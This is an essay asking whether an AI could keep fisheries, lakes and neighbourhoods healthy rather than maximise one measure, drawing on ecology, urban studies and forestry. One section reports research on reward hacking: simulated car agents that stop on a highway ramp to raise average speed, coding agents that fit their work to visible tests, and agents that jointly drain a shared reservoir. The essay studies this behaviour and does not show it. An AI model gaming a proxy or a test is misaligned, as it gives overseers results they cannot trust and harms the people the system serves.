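# Keeping a complex system healthy instead of maximising one quantity: whether an AI can be built to do it, and what it would need

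## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Fisheries, lakes and cities are complex systems. Each has many parts that act on one another, and people value each for how its parts work together. Most of these systems have managers, and the easiest way to manage one is to pick something measurable about it, such as the tonnes of fish landed in a year, and try to raise it. Stewardship instead means acting on a system to keep it healthy, and a healthy system is, roughly, one that goes on working in the ways people value. People and institutions have long tried to be stewards, with mixed results. It is an open question whether an artificial intelligence (AI) could be one, instead of maximising one measure. Work on this question comes from ecology, economics and control theory as well as from AI research.

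### A fishery, a lake and a street

How fast a stock of fish grows depends on how many fish there already are. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of AI agents that share an energy supply, traces the standard model of this growth to work by Schaefer in 1954. In that model the stock grows each year by r × s × (1 − s/K), where s is the present stock, r is the growth rate when fish are few, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the water can support. Few fish produce few young, and a crowded stock has little food to spare, so growth peaks when the stock is half of K. With the values in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), K is 10 units and r is 0.4. A stock of 5 then grows by 1 unit a year, while a stock of 2 or 8 grows by only 0.64. A fleet that takes exactly 1 unit a year from a stock of 5 could in principle keep fishing indefinitely.

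Total catch, the obvious number to maximise in a fishery, leaves out the other species that live off the fish or die in the same nets, the condition of the seabed, and how steady a living the crews make. Even the fish are hard to describe with one number, because their total weight alone does not show when a big generation has matured. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) describes simulations in which large fish were worth more than small ones. A program trained to manage the harvest using both the average and the total weight of the fish learned to let a big generation mature before harvesting it.

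The second example is a lake among farms. Farmers put phosphorus on their fields as fertiliser and manure, rain washes some of it into the lake, and algae feed on it until the water turns green and loses its oxygen. Ecologists call this eutrophication. A manager might maximise profit from the surrounding farmland. *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, 1999) points out that this figure omits what people lose when the lake deteriorates, including drinking water, irrigation and recreation. An economist can put a price on those losses and subtract them. It is harder to account for the phosphorus that builds up, slowly and out of sight, in soil and lake sediment. The paper notes that economic models usually leave out such slow variables because measuring them is very expensive and perhaps sometimes impossible.

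The best description of the third example, a city neighbourhood, comes from the urban critic Jane Jacobs in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961). Eighth Street in Greenwich Village, New York, was nondescript until a property owner, Charles Abrams, built a small night club and an unusual cinema there. These drew people in the evenings, the evening crowd supported new shops, and the shops drew more people by day. Restaurants did well both day and evening and earned more per square foot than anything else on the street. Landlords therefore let to more and more of them, and the bookstores, galleries and craftsmen who had helped to make the street attractive began to leave. Earnings per square foot is a sensible number for a landlord to maximise, but it leaves out the mix of businesses that produced the earnings. Jacobs expected Eighth Street to end up deserted if this continued.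 Her evidence is close observation of particular places, including some in New York, Philadelphia and Boston, and she offers little measurement of how often success ends this way.

The liveliness of Eighth Street is an emergent property, meaning a feature of a whole that depends on how its parts interact and that no part has alone. Jacobs, borrowing a phrase from the scientist Warren Weaver, called cities problems of "organized complexity", in which up to several dozen quantities vary at once and affect one another. Averages describe a gas well because its many molecules move haphazardly, but they and totals describe a street poorly, because total income can keep rising for a while as the mix of businesses becomes less varied.

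### States, policies and rewards

Much of the technical work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) introduces the terms using the fishery. The state is the condition of the system at a given moment, here the size of the stock. An action is something the manager can do, here setting a quota. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "allow no fishing below 5 units, and above 5 catch the surplus". The reward is the number the manager receives after each action, here the catch. An agent is whatever chooses the actions, and training adjusts its policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

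Discounting the future means counting later rewards for less than earlier ones. A fishery manager multiplies next year's catch by a factor γ, the catch of the year after by γ², and so on. If γ is 0.9, a tonne of fish ten years from now counts for about a third of a tonne today. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, examined when a sole owner would profit from fishing a stock to extinction. Fish left in the water are a kind of investment that grows at its own rate, so if the owner discounts the future steeply enough, catching every fish can be the most profitable choice. If the stock needs a minimum size to survive and starts out small enough, extinction is the most profitable choice at any discount rate. In both cases, the owner drives the fish to extinction by correctly maximising the chosen quantity.

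A maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score on one measure. That measure is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy as faulty whenever it ranks outcomes in a different order from the true objective. For example, earnings per square foot may rank a street of restaurants above a street with a mix of uses, even though residents and visitors would prefer the mix.

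Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. High earnings were a fair sign that Eighth Street was thriving while they resulted from its mix of tenants, but a much worse one once landlords picked tenants for their earnings. The law is less universal than its usual wording suggests. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a proxy as the true goal plus an error. Pushing the proxy up remains useful if the highest scores come mostly from real merit, but pushing it far enough can make things worse if they come mostly from error.

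Feedback occurs when a change in one part of a system affects other parts in ways that strengthen or weaken the original change. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how underwater plants help keep a shallow lake clear. They hold the mud down, take up nutrients, and give the tiny animals that eat algae a place to hide from fish. The clear water then lets in the light that the plants need. Feedback can also keep a lake murky. Too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow, so waves and feeding fish stir up the bare mud and make the water murkier.

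The feedback loops in the clear lake absorb extra phosphorus up to a threshold, past which the lake abruptly turns murky. A threshold like this, where a system shifts to a different state that is hard to reverse, is called a tipping point. Once the lake has crossed it, cutting phosphorus back to its earlier level may not make the water clear again.

Real lakes may change more gradually. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, looked for the two states in data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States and did not find them. In five-year averages, nutrient levels accounted for more than 80% of the variation in algae, and the relationship was smooth. The lake with a sharp threshold is therefore best treated as a well-understood model whose fit to real lakes is disputed. Recovery can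 be slow with or without a threshold, because phosphorus already in the soil keeps washing into the lake. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, Carpenter calls this kind of eutrophication irreversible without substantial changes in soil management.

### Three kinds of instruction

"Make the catch as large as possible" has no stopping point, because a bigger catch is always better. "Bring the stock to 5 units" does have one, and overshooting is a failure too. A third kind of instruction names several things at once and asks for none of them to be perfect: keep the stock above 4 units, the yearly catch above half a unit, and the number of seabirds that drown in the nets below some agreed figure. The manager may move about freely inside those limits. (Whether any policy can stay inside them for ever is a mathematical question, and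 viability theory is the field that studies it.)

In simple cases these instructions can lead to much the same behaviour, so maximising is not reckless in itself. For a single species in the textbook model, holding the stock at a target size, adjusted for discounting, maximises the long-run catch. When Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained an agent to maximise catch in a simulated fishery, it kept slightly more fish in the water than the mathematical optimum and scored about as well.

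The instructions can lead to different decisions about things the measure omits. Suppose that heavier nets would raise the catch by half a percent and wreck the seabed. A manager told to maximise the catch would use them. A manager who has already met every limit has no reason to use them, but is still free to unless someone has set a limit for the seabed. A target can also harm what it omits. The policy that holds the stock at its best size allows no fishing in a year when the stock falls below that size, which is hard on crews with loans to repay. Adding a minimum catch would make that conflict explicit, and someone would have to resolve it.

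The case for limits in systems with many interacting parts goes back to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) summarises his view that achieving a goal means "keeping many interconnected variables within desirable limits", rather than reaching one target state or maximising one value. Part of the argument is practical, because to maximise a single score for the whole fishery, someone must decide how many tonnes of fish are worth one drowned albatross, and do the same for every other pair of things that matter. Setting limits doesn't require that exchange rate, so people who could never agree on it might still agree on how many dead albatrosses are too many.

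Heylighen argues that no one can write down a complete score for an open-ended system, because the interacting variables produce more outcomes than any computer could evaluate. That seems right, but the same argument applies to a complete list of limits. If limits have an advantage, it must be that they work better than a score when incomplete. It probably helps that a system within its limits has no pressure to push further. Some critics would also object that staying within limits is just maximising an unusual score, which needs a separate answer.

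Abrams, the landlord on Eighth Street, is a small human example. Worried by what was happening there, he looked for tenants other than restaurants for much of his property on the street. He still needed rents near what a restaurant would pay, and Jacobs reports that he sometimes had to search hard. He was trying to satisfy two conditions at once, and he accepted less than the maximum rent, even though rent was the easier of the two to measure.

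### Why AI makes the question pressing

People were trying to maximise single measures long before AI. The damage is limited partly because a human manager tries a few familiar methods and then stops. A more capable optimiser searches through more options, and the highest-scoring action may be one that nobody considered when they chose the measure.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, showed this in simulators. In one simulator, a program controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The real aim was short journeys, and the proxy was high average speed. Smaller models merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger models raised the average speed by stopping on the ramp instead of merging, which left their passengers stuck. The paper tested nine faulty proxies, covering traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and a video game. In five of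 them the true result worsened as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five it dropped suddenly. The remaining four proxies did no such harm, so a flawed measure can cause trouble but doesn't always.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) state the worry mathematically. One of their examples is an AI that maintains an energy grid's software. If it acted at random, it would do little harm, because even getting a change accepted takes skill. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that maximises almost any fixed measure of outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the AI's capability to the right level avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. How worried a grid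 operator should be depends on whether real grids and AI systems meet these conditions, which the proof cannot establish.

*SpecBench* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compares AI coding agents' results on tests they can see with their results on hidden tests of the same task. A wide gap suggests that an agent has fitted its work to the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, apparently because they were better at working out what the tests were for, but even the strongest still had one. More capable AIs seem to be better both at understanding what people meant and at exploiting what they wrote. Coding tests cannot show which effect would be stronger in an AI managing a fishery or a city.

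Researchers are proposing AI agents as managers of shared resources. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues tested what quotas their trained agent would have set for Argentine hake, a stock that declined markedly between 1986 and 2014. Its quotas were well below the actual catches, and it would have closed the fishery as the decline continued. They add that nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a scheme for putting AI agents under the control of the communities they affect, and rates agents that manage municipal or grid resources as strong candidates for it. In *Kami of the Commons*, Hu (2026) imagines an AI steward for every forest, river and neighbourhood, and insists that it should not be an "optimizer". Hu reports a three-hour workshop with fifteen participants and offers the paper as a provocation, so it is a sign of interest more than evidence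 that such stewards would work.

Poor human management helps explain the interest in using AI. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) cites figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization showing that 37.6% of the world's fish stocks are overfished. An official at the organization blames insufficient management more than illegal fishing.

An AI manager may also share the system with other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers several agents that draw on one reservoir or one transmission line. Each takes what its own task requires, which is reasonable from its own perspective, but together they can drain the reservoir or overload the line. Restraint by a single agent does not help much, because less restrained agents quickly take what it leaves.

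## What it means for an ecosystem or a city to be healthy

A steward told to keep a lake healthy needs to know what counts as failure, and defining health as "it goes on working in the ways people value" is too vague to settle that. Ecologists have proposed many more precise definitions. Costanza and Mageau (1999), in *What is a healthy ecosystem?*, list six from earlier work, which equate health with homeostasis, absence of disease, diversity, resilience, vigour, or balance between a system's components. Most definitions draw on one or more of three ideas: a healthy system is close to some reference state, keeps functioning, or can recover from a shock.

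### Closeness to a reference state

Comparing an ecosystem with a reference state is the easiest idea to put into practice. OzCoasts' *Ecosystem Health* cites guidelines for Australia and New Zealand that define health as an ecosystem's condition and functioning compared with what people think is normal. For the lake among farms, a manager might compare the plants, fish and water clarity with records from before the farmers used fertiliser, or with a similar lake that has no farms nearby.

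Measurements alone can't determine the reference, so someone has to choose it. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) recounts the history of a small crater lake in Italy. For many centuries the lake had low productivity, while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Then, in about 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia, which slightly altered the flow of water, and the lake began to turn eutrophic. Anyone restoring the lake today would have to decide whether to use its state before or after the road was built as the reference.

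Climate change makes an ecosystem's historical state a less reliable guide to its welfare. *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited* (McShane, 2014) describes projects on the plains of eastern Colorado that try to turn farmland back into shortgrass prairie. Restorers assumed that whatever did well there in the past would do well there in future, so they treated the historical state as a fair proxy for the ecosystem's welfare. In a warmer climate, the old prairie may be unable to survive there. Some conservation biologists now favour moving threatened species to places where they have never lived, which takes those places further from their own historical state.

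Choosing a reference period is harder still for a neighbourhood. Eighth Street was nondescript at first, then lively, and then increasingly full of restaurants. Most people would pick the lively period because the street worked well then, but they would already be using some other idea of health to make that choice.

### Continued functioning, and two kinds of recovery

The American conservationist Aldo Leopold wrote in the 1940s about the health of land, by which he meant its capacity to renew itself. In the best-known later definition, from Robert Costanza and colleagues in 1992, an ecosystem is healthy if it stays active, keeps its organisation and autonomy, and withstands stress. Researchers still use this definition, and *Ecosystem health, ecosystem services, and the well-being of humans* (2022) opens with almost the same words.

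This definition allows the parts of a system to change. If one species of water flea dies out and another grazes the algae just as heavily, the lake is still functioning. The definition is less clear about how much can change before the system becomes a different one. Lakes and forests go through succession, in which one community of species gradually replaces another, sometimes with no human involvement. Costanza and Mageau answer that a healthy system lasts for its full expected life span. A clear lake might have turned green eventually, but farm runoff makes it happen too soon. This answer suits cases where the human cause is obvious, but it depends on knowing how long the lake would have stayed clear without the runoff, and no one has a similar estimate for a shopping street.

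Recovery needs even more care because ecologists use "resilience" in two senses, which Holling separated in 1973. He defined stability as the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. He defined resilience as how much disturbance a system can absorb and still keep working in the same way. A marble in a steep, narrow bowl returns quickly after a small push, but a larger push knocks it out. A wide bowl keeps the marble in after a harder push. Other ecologists later used "resilience" for the speed of return, so two papers can report opposite findings about the resilience of the same lake without contradicting each other.

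Holling's main example is the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks conifers in eastern Canada. In most years it is very rare, and balsam fir crowds out the spruce and birch. When several dry years come while much of the fir is mature, the budworm multiplies faster than its predators can control it. It kills most of the mature fir, then runs out of food, and its population collapses. Spruce and birch, which it damages less or not at all, gain ground, and young fir grows up among them. By the time Holling wrote, there had been six of these outbreaks since the early 1700s. Budworm numbers are very unstable, but without the outbreaks the fir would drive out the other trees. Holling concludes that the forest owes its "enormous resilience" to this instability.

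Fire has a similar role in the forests of Wisconsin, where each burn restarts a sequence of changes and the forest persists by repeating it. A survey a year after a fire would find the forest far from any mature reference state, but it could still be healthy, so a fair comparison has to cover the whole cycle. Holling also cites thirty years of data on Canada's major forest insects. Populations in harsh climates fluctuated widely but survived extremes, while those in mild climates were steadier but coped less well with extremes.

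A system can be resilient in a state nobody wants. Holling observes that farmers have found insect pests extremely hard to wipe out. Stirred-up mud helps keep a murky lake murky, which makes that state resilient, so a steward told only to maximise resilience might leave the lake as it is. Someone has to decide first which state is worth preserving, and who that should be is a political question.

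### Putting health into one number

Since each idea is incomplete, combining them is tempting. *Ecosystem health* (2020), an encyclopedia entry, gives the best-known index, which grew out of Costanza's 1992 definition:

health = vigour × organisation × resilience

Vigour is the system's level of activity, such as the growth of plants in a lake or the gross domestic product of an economy. Organisation is the number and diversity of interactions between the parts. Costanza (2012) calls a failed system "crystallised" if, like ice or rock, it has no vigour, "eutrophic" if it has no organisation, and "brittle" if it has no resilience. Costanza and Mageau think plantations and fish farms are close to brittle. Multiplying the components handles these extremes well, because a zero on any one makes the whole score zero.

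It does much worse in between. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clear lake scores 1 on every component and an ecologist scores two other bodies of water against it.

| | Vigour | Organisation | Resilience | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Over-fertilised lake | 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Fish farm | 4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

The over-fertilised lake ties with the clear one because its heavy growth of algae exactly offsets its lower scores on the other components, and the fish farm beats both. When components are multiplied together, doubling one cancels the halving of another, but the definition of health does not justify that rate of exchange. Squaring the organisation score would halve the over-fertilised lake's total. Capping vigour at the clear lake's level would cut the total to a third, but this would use the clear lake as a reference state, which the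 index was supposed to avoid.

Real lakes can lose organisation while growth is heavy. In parts of Lake Erie, according to Holling, a single species of alga never reported in the United States before 1961 came to make up as much as 99% of the floating algae. Costanza and Mageau would not call such a lake healthy, because they describe health as a balance between the three components and consider vigour alone an inadequate measure. Multiplying the components together does not capture that balance.

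Their measure of resilience has the same weakness. They divide the largest stress from which a system can recover by the time it takes to recover, which merges two senses of resilience that Holling had separated. A lake that can absorb 10 tonnes of phosphorus and needs five years to recover would score 2, and so would a lake that can absorb only 2 tonnes but recovers in one year. Yet a spill of 3 tonnes would permanently change the second lake, while the first could recover.

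For organisation they use a formula from the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz. It measures how well one can predict where a unit of food will go from knowing where it came from:

AMI = Σ (Tᵢⱼ/T) × log₂(Tᵢⱼ × T / (Tᵢ × Tⱼ))

AMI stands for average mutual information. Tᵢⱼ is the flow from species i to species j, Tᵢ is everything that leaves i, Tⱼ is everything that enters j, and T is the total flow. Using base 2 for the logarithm gives AMI in bits. Suppose there are two prey species and two predators, and each prey supplies one unit of food a year. If each predator eats only its own prey, AMI is 1 bit, because you can identify the predator from the prey. If both predators eat both prey equally, AMI is 0. But the second food web has more spare routes. If one predator dies out, the other still eats both prey, whereas in the first web one prey loses its only predator. More organisation of this kind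 can therefore mean less resilience.

Costanza and Mageau accept this trade-off and, instead of using the product, plot organisation against spare routes, with a healthy region somewhere in the middle. When they plotted six estuaries, the fairly pristine Kromme in South Africa appeared in a healthier position than the polluted Swartkops. This is encouraging, but with only six estuaries and explanations supplied afterwards, it is more a demonstration than a test. The healthy region also has to shift between types of ecosystem because, for example, an estuary's environment is less predictable than the open ocean's.

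The ecologist Glenn Suter objected to indices of this sort in 1993, and *Ecosystem health* quotes his complaint that they use "nonsense units". If vigour is in grams of carbon per square metre per year, organisation in bits, and resilience in tonnes of phosphorus per year of recovery, the units of their product correspond to nothing anyone can observe. Scoring each component against a reference lake removes the units but does not answer his more serious objections. One component can mask another, and a manager cannot tell from a high or low total what caused it, as the invented lakes above illustrate.

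Critics also say that calling an ecosystem healthy treats it as an organism, an idea most ecologists have abandoned. Species often live in the same place because they tolerate the same conditions, and *Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems* quotes a conservation biologist who calls the integrated community "a myth". The philosopher Dale Jamieson accepts that "ecosystem health" may be useful rhetoric but doubts its value as a technical term in policy.

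David Rapport, one of the idea's main defenders, concedes in *Evaluating ecosystem health* that there are no strictly objective criteria for judging health. He adds that the same is true of human health, where doctors also rely on norms and on what people find desirable. That is a good reply to the charge of subjectivity, but it doesn't fix the formula. Rapport (1998) offers a more practical improvement, requiring an absence of signs of distress as well as the three components. A bloom of toxic algae would then count against a lake however high its vigour.

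Official accounts have also mostly kept the measurements separate. The United Nations adopted a statistical standard for ecosystem accounting in 2021. Its condition accounts cover physical state (such as water clarity), chemical state (such as phosphorus), the composition, structure and functioning of the living community, and the pattern of the surrounding landscape. Accountants convert each measurement to a score from 0 to 1, based on where it falls between a low and a high reference level. If those levels for clarity are 0 and 4 metres, a lake where one can see 1 metre down scores 0.25. A country may combine the scores into an index, but the account keeps the separate scores, so a reader can still see that growth is up and clarity is down. The scores still depend on the reference levels, which are difficult to choose.

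### Whether an ecosystem has a good of its own

A doctor can ask what would be good for a patient, but it is not obvious that anyone can ask the same about a lake. OpenMind points out that ecology's task is harder than medicine's because nobody can say precisely which whole is supposed to benefit: a species, a community, an ecosystem or the biosphere. A lake's shore marks its boundary, but some other ecosystems have boundaries that are partly political. The philosopher Jay Odenbaugh gave Greater Yellowstone as an example in a talk summarised in *Liveblogging the conference* (2008).

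McShane details the usual argument, based on evolution, that ecosystems have no good of their own. It comes from philosophers who believe that every living organism matters morally. Plants feel nothing, so these philosophers need another basis for claiming that things can go well or badly for a plant, and they find it in biological functions. Animals have hearts today because past hearts pumped blood and natural selection favoured the animals that had them. Pumping blood is therefore the heart's function, and fulfilling it is one of the animal's interests. An ecosystem doesn't reproduce, so natural selection can't favour one ecosystem's traits over another's. On this view, an ecosystem has no functions and hence no interests, and water plants that keep a lake clear do so only as a by-product of growing.

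McShane replies that biology no longer separates individuals from wholes so cleanly. Biologists now distinguish several roles in natural selection, including the thing that gets copied and the thing that interacts directly with the environment, and one entity need not fill them all. Human bodies contain communities of microbes, and human DNA contains remnants of viruses. If a person is partly a community, it is harder to say that individuals have interests but communities never do. McShane claims only that this removes an obstacle to thinking that communities have interests. That limited claim seems justified, though it doesn't show that a lake is much like a person.

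Functions can also be defined without evolution. Odenbaugh (2019), in *Functions in Ecosystem Ecology*, argues that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. Water plants then have the function of keeping a lake clear, but algae have the function of keeping it green, and the definition gives no reason to prefer a clear lake to a green one. This account may be all that ecologists need for research, but it gives a steward no goal. It also risks including too much. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, discusses the objection that if functional organisation is enough for having interests, then machines have interests too.

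McShane's *Ecosystem Health* nevertheless argues that, on most understandings of what an ecosystem is, an ecosystem can literally be healthy, because health means keeping the structures and functions that are good for the thing in question. People decide where one ecosystem stops and the next begins, and their interests influence that decision, but McShane argues that this doesn't mean they also decide what is good for the ecosystem. The philosopher James Nelson thinks that calling an ecosystem ill can itself give a reason to act, because "ill" both describes and evaluates. The philosopher Bryan Norton denies that ecologists need a theory of what is good for the ecosystem itself to diagnose and protect it.

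The dispute makes little practical difference for a lake that supplies drinking water, since people already have enough reason to keep it clean. It matters more for a remote lake that nobody uses. If such a lake has no good of its own, turning it green harms only some of the creatures in it, and others would thrive.

One can also value an ecosystem without attributing interests to it. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and he called wholes whose value differs from that sum organic unities. His best-known example is a person's awareness of something beautiful. He thought that awareness alone has little value, as does a beautiful object that nobody perceives, but that the two together have great value. This is a claim about value, so it differs from the claim that wholes can have emergent properties. For example,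 a traffic jam is an emergent property of cars on a road, but no one values it. *The Nature of Value*, McShane's dissertation, argues that a theory like Moore's can easily explain why ecosystems have value in themselves without claiming that they have well-being.

Moore's principle is a reason not to score a lake by adding up scores for its species, or a street by adding up scores for its shops. No other formula follows from the principle, and multiplying the scores would be just as arbitrary as adding them.

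### What makes a city work

Unlike a lake, a city is made up of people, and nobody doubts that people have interests. McShane notes that Western ethicists have long resisted the view that only the interests of the state or some other whole count, because that view has accompanied some of the worst things people have done. A neighbourhood's health must therefore depend at least partly on how well it serves the people who live in it and use it.

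Weaver contrasted organised complexity with problems that involve only two or so variables, such as the pressure and volume of a gas. Jacobs applies the contrast to a neighbourhood park. How many people use the park depends on its design and on who is nearby at what hours. Who is nearby depends on the surrounding shops, offices and homes, which depend in turn on the age of the buildings, the length of the blocks and the park itself. Planners who worked from a ratio of open space to population were treating the park as a two-variable problem, although a park can meet the ratio and still be empty.

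The architect Christopher Alexander tried to describe this interdependence mathematically in *A City is Not a Tree* (1965). He starts from a street corner in Berkeley, California, with a drugstore, a traffic light and a newspaper rack in the store's entrance. People waiting for the light read the headlines, and some buy a paper. The light, the pavement and the rack therefore work together as one unit. The drugstore, its entrance and the rack form another, so the rack belongs to both.

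Alexander calls a collection of units a tree if any two of them are either entirely separate or one inside the other. If six elements of a city are numbered 1 to 6, the units [34], [345] and [3456] can all belong to one tree, because each is inside the next. The units [123] and [234] cannot, because they share 2 and 3 and neither contains the other. He calls a collection with overlaps a semilattice if the elements shared by any two overlapping units also form a unit. So if [234] and [345] are in the collection, [34] must be in it too. (Strictly, his own example fails this test, because it includes [123] and [234] but not [23].) Because its units can't overlap, a tree with 20 elements can have at most 19 units of more than one element, while a semilattice can have over a million.

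Alexander argues that planners design cities as trees, with each part nested inside a single larger one, because trees are easy to hold in the mind. His best evidence comes from Middlesbrough in England, a city of 200,000 that the planner Ruth Glass proposed to divide into 29 neighbourhoods. Glass checked where the users of schools, clubs, post offices and grocers around one neighbourhood lived. The areas overlapped but did not match each other or the neighbourhood. A plan that gave each neighbourhood a self-contained set of services would have cut across most of the ties between people and the services they used.

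The contrast is useful, but Alexander claimed too much for it. In *A city is not a semilattice either*, Harary and Rockey (1976) object that his units vary between examples, from traffic lights to whole neighbourhoods. They also show that an ordinary street grid is not a semilattice, but the walking routes in a rigid ideal city designed in 1619 form one, so the abstract structure can't distinguish living cities from dead ones. Alexander warned that overlap is not enough, since "a garbage can is full of overlap". He thought the right overlap for a modern city was almost certainly different from the old one, and admitted he could not yet draw it.

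It still helps to look at how a street's businesses support one another, because its health depends more on that than on which businesses it has. The same is true of the budworm forest. Shops close on any healthy street, and a steward who kept every shop open would leave no room for the next Abrams. On Eighth Street the closures did harm because the replacements were so alike. Earnings per square foot, which a landlord might take for vigour, rose as the mix became less varied, much as algae multiply in the fertilised lake. If a craftsman takes over a bookshop's lease, people still come to the street by day for different reasons. If the lease goes to yet another restaurant, the street loses some of that variety, and people might not notice because no shopfront is empty.

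## Why pushing one measure as far as possible damages the rest

Each landlord on Eighth Street controlled only a few shopfronts. In the nineteenth century, German foresters applied similar reasoning to whole landscapes, and their plantations are a well-documented example of how maximising one measure can damage a complex system.

### Spruce, fish and roads

Overcutting, grazing and the raking up of fallen leaves had already left German forests in poor condition when industry began to demand more wood. Perry (1998), in *The Scientific Basis of Forestry*, describes how foresters turned to soil rent theory in the mid-1800s. They treated the land, the standing trees and the cost of planting as capital that should earn interest. For each site they worked out which species would earn the most and at what age to fell it. They mostly chose Norway spruce, grown without other species and felled long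 before the end of its natural life. Foresters in central Europe cleared native broadleaved and mixed forest to make room for it.

The plantations produced a lot of wood at first. *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century* (Axer, Kluckow and Wagner, 2022) reports that storms and insects later did widespread damage to the large, even-aged stands, while the topsoil became more acidic and some nutrients less available. In 1923 a forester called Wiedemann reported that spruce grew more slowly after several cycles of planting and felling. The soil rent calculation did not include soil fertility, which Perry describes as an emergent property because it comes from the interaction of nutrients, organic matter, soil structure, soil organisms and plants.

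This kind of damage is easy to miss because it can appear late. Perry notes that young pines often grow better where machines have cleared the ground thoroughly, mainly because they have fewer weeds to compete with. But in one American trial, 31-year-old pines on plots where machines had pushed the debris into piles held 23% less wood than pines on plots where crews had burned the debris in place. A forester who measured only the young trees could easily have recommended the wrong treatment.

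*Results of the 2022 National Forest Inventory* (Riedel, 2024) reports that the volume of standing spruce in Germany fell by 220 million cubic metres, or 18.2%, between 2017 and 2022. The area of spruce shrank by 460,000 hectares between 2012 and 2022, while the volume of beech, oak and pine increased. Since 2017, Germany's forests have released more carbon dioxide than they have absorbed.

It is unclear how much of this is due to growing one species at a time, because Riedel attributes the losses to drought and bark beetles and doesn't compare pure stands with mixed ones. There is also good evidence against a general decline in growth. In *Changes of Tree and Stand Growth*, Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues (2022) compared 202 long-term spruce plots in Europe with yield tables from the first half of the twentieth century and found that the plots had produced far more wood than predicted.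 Likely reasons include warmer weather, more carbon dioxide, nitrogen from polluted air and the end of leaf-raking. But these plots were fully stocked, so they show how well spruce grows while it is standing and give little evidence of how often storms and beetles bring it down. Pretzsch and colleagues add that a mixed forest may grow more slowly in stable conditions, because some of its species are always outside their best range, but that its growth is steadier when conditions change. The plantations' main weakness was probably their vulnerability to shocks, which a measure of yearly growth does not capture.

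By the 1880s, foresters were warning of disease and poor soil in German plantations (Jönsson, 2024, *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures*). The Swedish forest scientist Henrik Hesselman recommended mixing beech with conifers to improve the soil because he wanted the highest possible yields. The plantations' problems therefore came at least partly from an oversimplified idea of how a forest produces wood, not only from the wish for more of it.

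In the 1920s, foresters in the Ore Mountains of Saxony acted on similar ideas by planting circles of beech, 10 to 25 metres across, among the spruce. About a century later, Axer and colleagues examined the soil around four of these circles. It was most biologically active inside them, and the benefit reached about 40 metres from the centre. Four is a small sample, but the finding suggests that a modest number of trees planted to improve the soil can help the timber trees around them.

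Fisheries also have a history of aiming for the most that nature can supply. Maximum sustainable yield is the largest catch that a stock can replace every year, and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea makes it a reference point for managers. In a textbook model, it is 1 unit a year from a stock of 5. Suppose a manager fixes the quota at 1 and disease then cuts the stock to 4. The stock now grows by only 0.96 units a year, so the fleet catches slightly more than the fish replace, and the gap widens every year. After ten years the stock is still about 3.4, and the decline might not alarm anyone because fish are hard to count, but by year 22 there are no fish left.

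If the catch were cut by a tenth, to a quota of 0.9, the stock would settle at about 6.6 and would recover from any shock that left more than about 3.4. A manager could also avoid the collapse by cutting the quota whenever the stock fell, but would have to notice the fall in time.

Widening a crowded road can fail to speed up traffic. Faster journeys attract people who used to drive at another time, take another route, go by bus or stay at home, and their cars fill the new lanes. Transport economists call this induced demand. People who still take the bus may also wait longer. If a bus comes every ten minutes, the average wait is five minutes. If enough passengers switch to driving, the operator may run a bus only every fifteen minutes, which raises the average wait to seven and a half minutes and persuades more passengers to drive. Average traffic speed doesn't measure the quality of the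 bus service, even though the buses helped keep traffic moving.

### How suppressing variation removes resilience

*Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) argues that cases like the spruce plantations share a mechanism. Managers want a steady supply of something, so they reduce the natural variation in the system that provides it. This makes the system less resilient, and a shock it would once have absorbed causes a crisis.

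This could happen for at least two reasons. First, variation keeps alive the parts of a system that are useful in bad times. If foresters prevented every budworm outbreak, for example, fir would take over, and the forest would have little else to fall back on if a fir disease arrived. Second, small disturbances can prevent large ones. Small fires burn dead wood, so if crews put out every small fire for fifty years, the next one they fail to control may have fifty years of fuel.

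Cox (2016), in *The pathology of command and control*, combines this account with related work by James Scott and James Acheson and describes the steps. Managers decide that the problem is simple and concentrate on one or a few outputs. They measure those outputs, find a way to raise them, and suppress whatever gets in the way. The functions they ignored then deteriorate, and so does the system that depends on them. The managers respond with more control, which treats the symptoms and makes the underlying problem worse.

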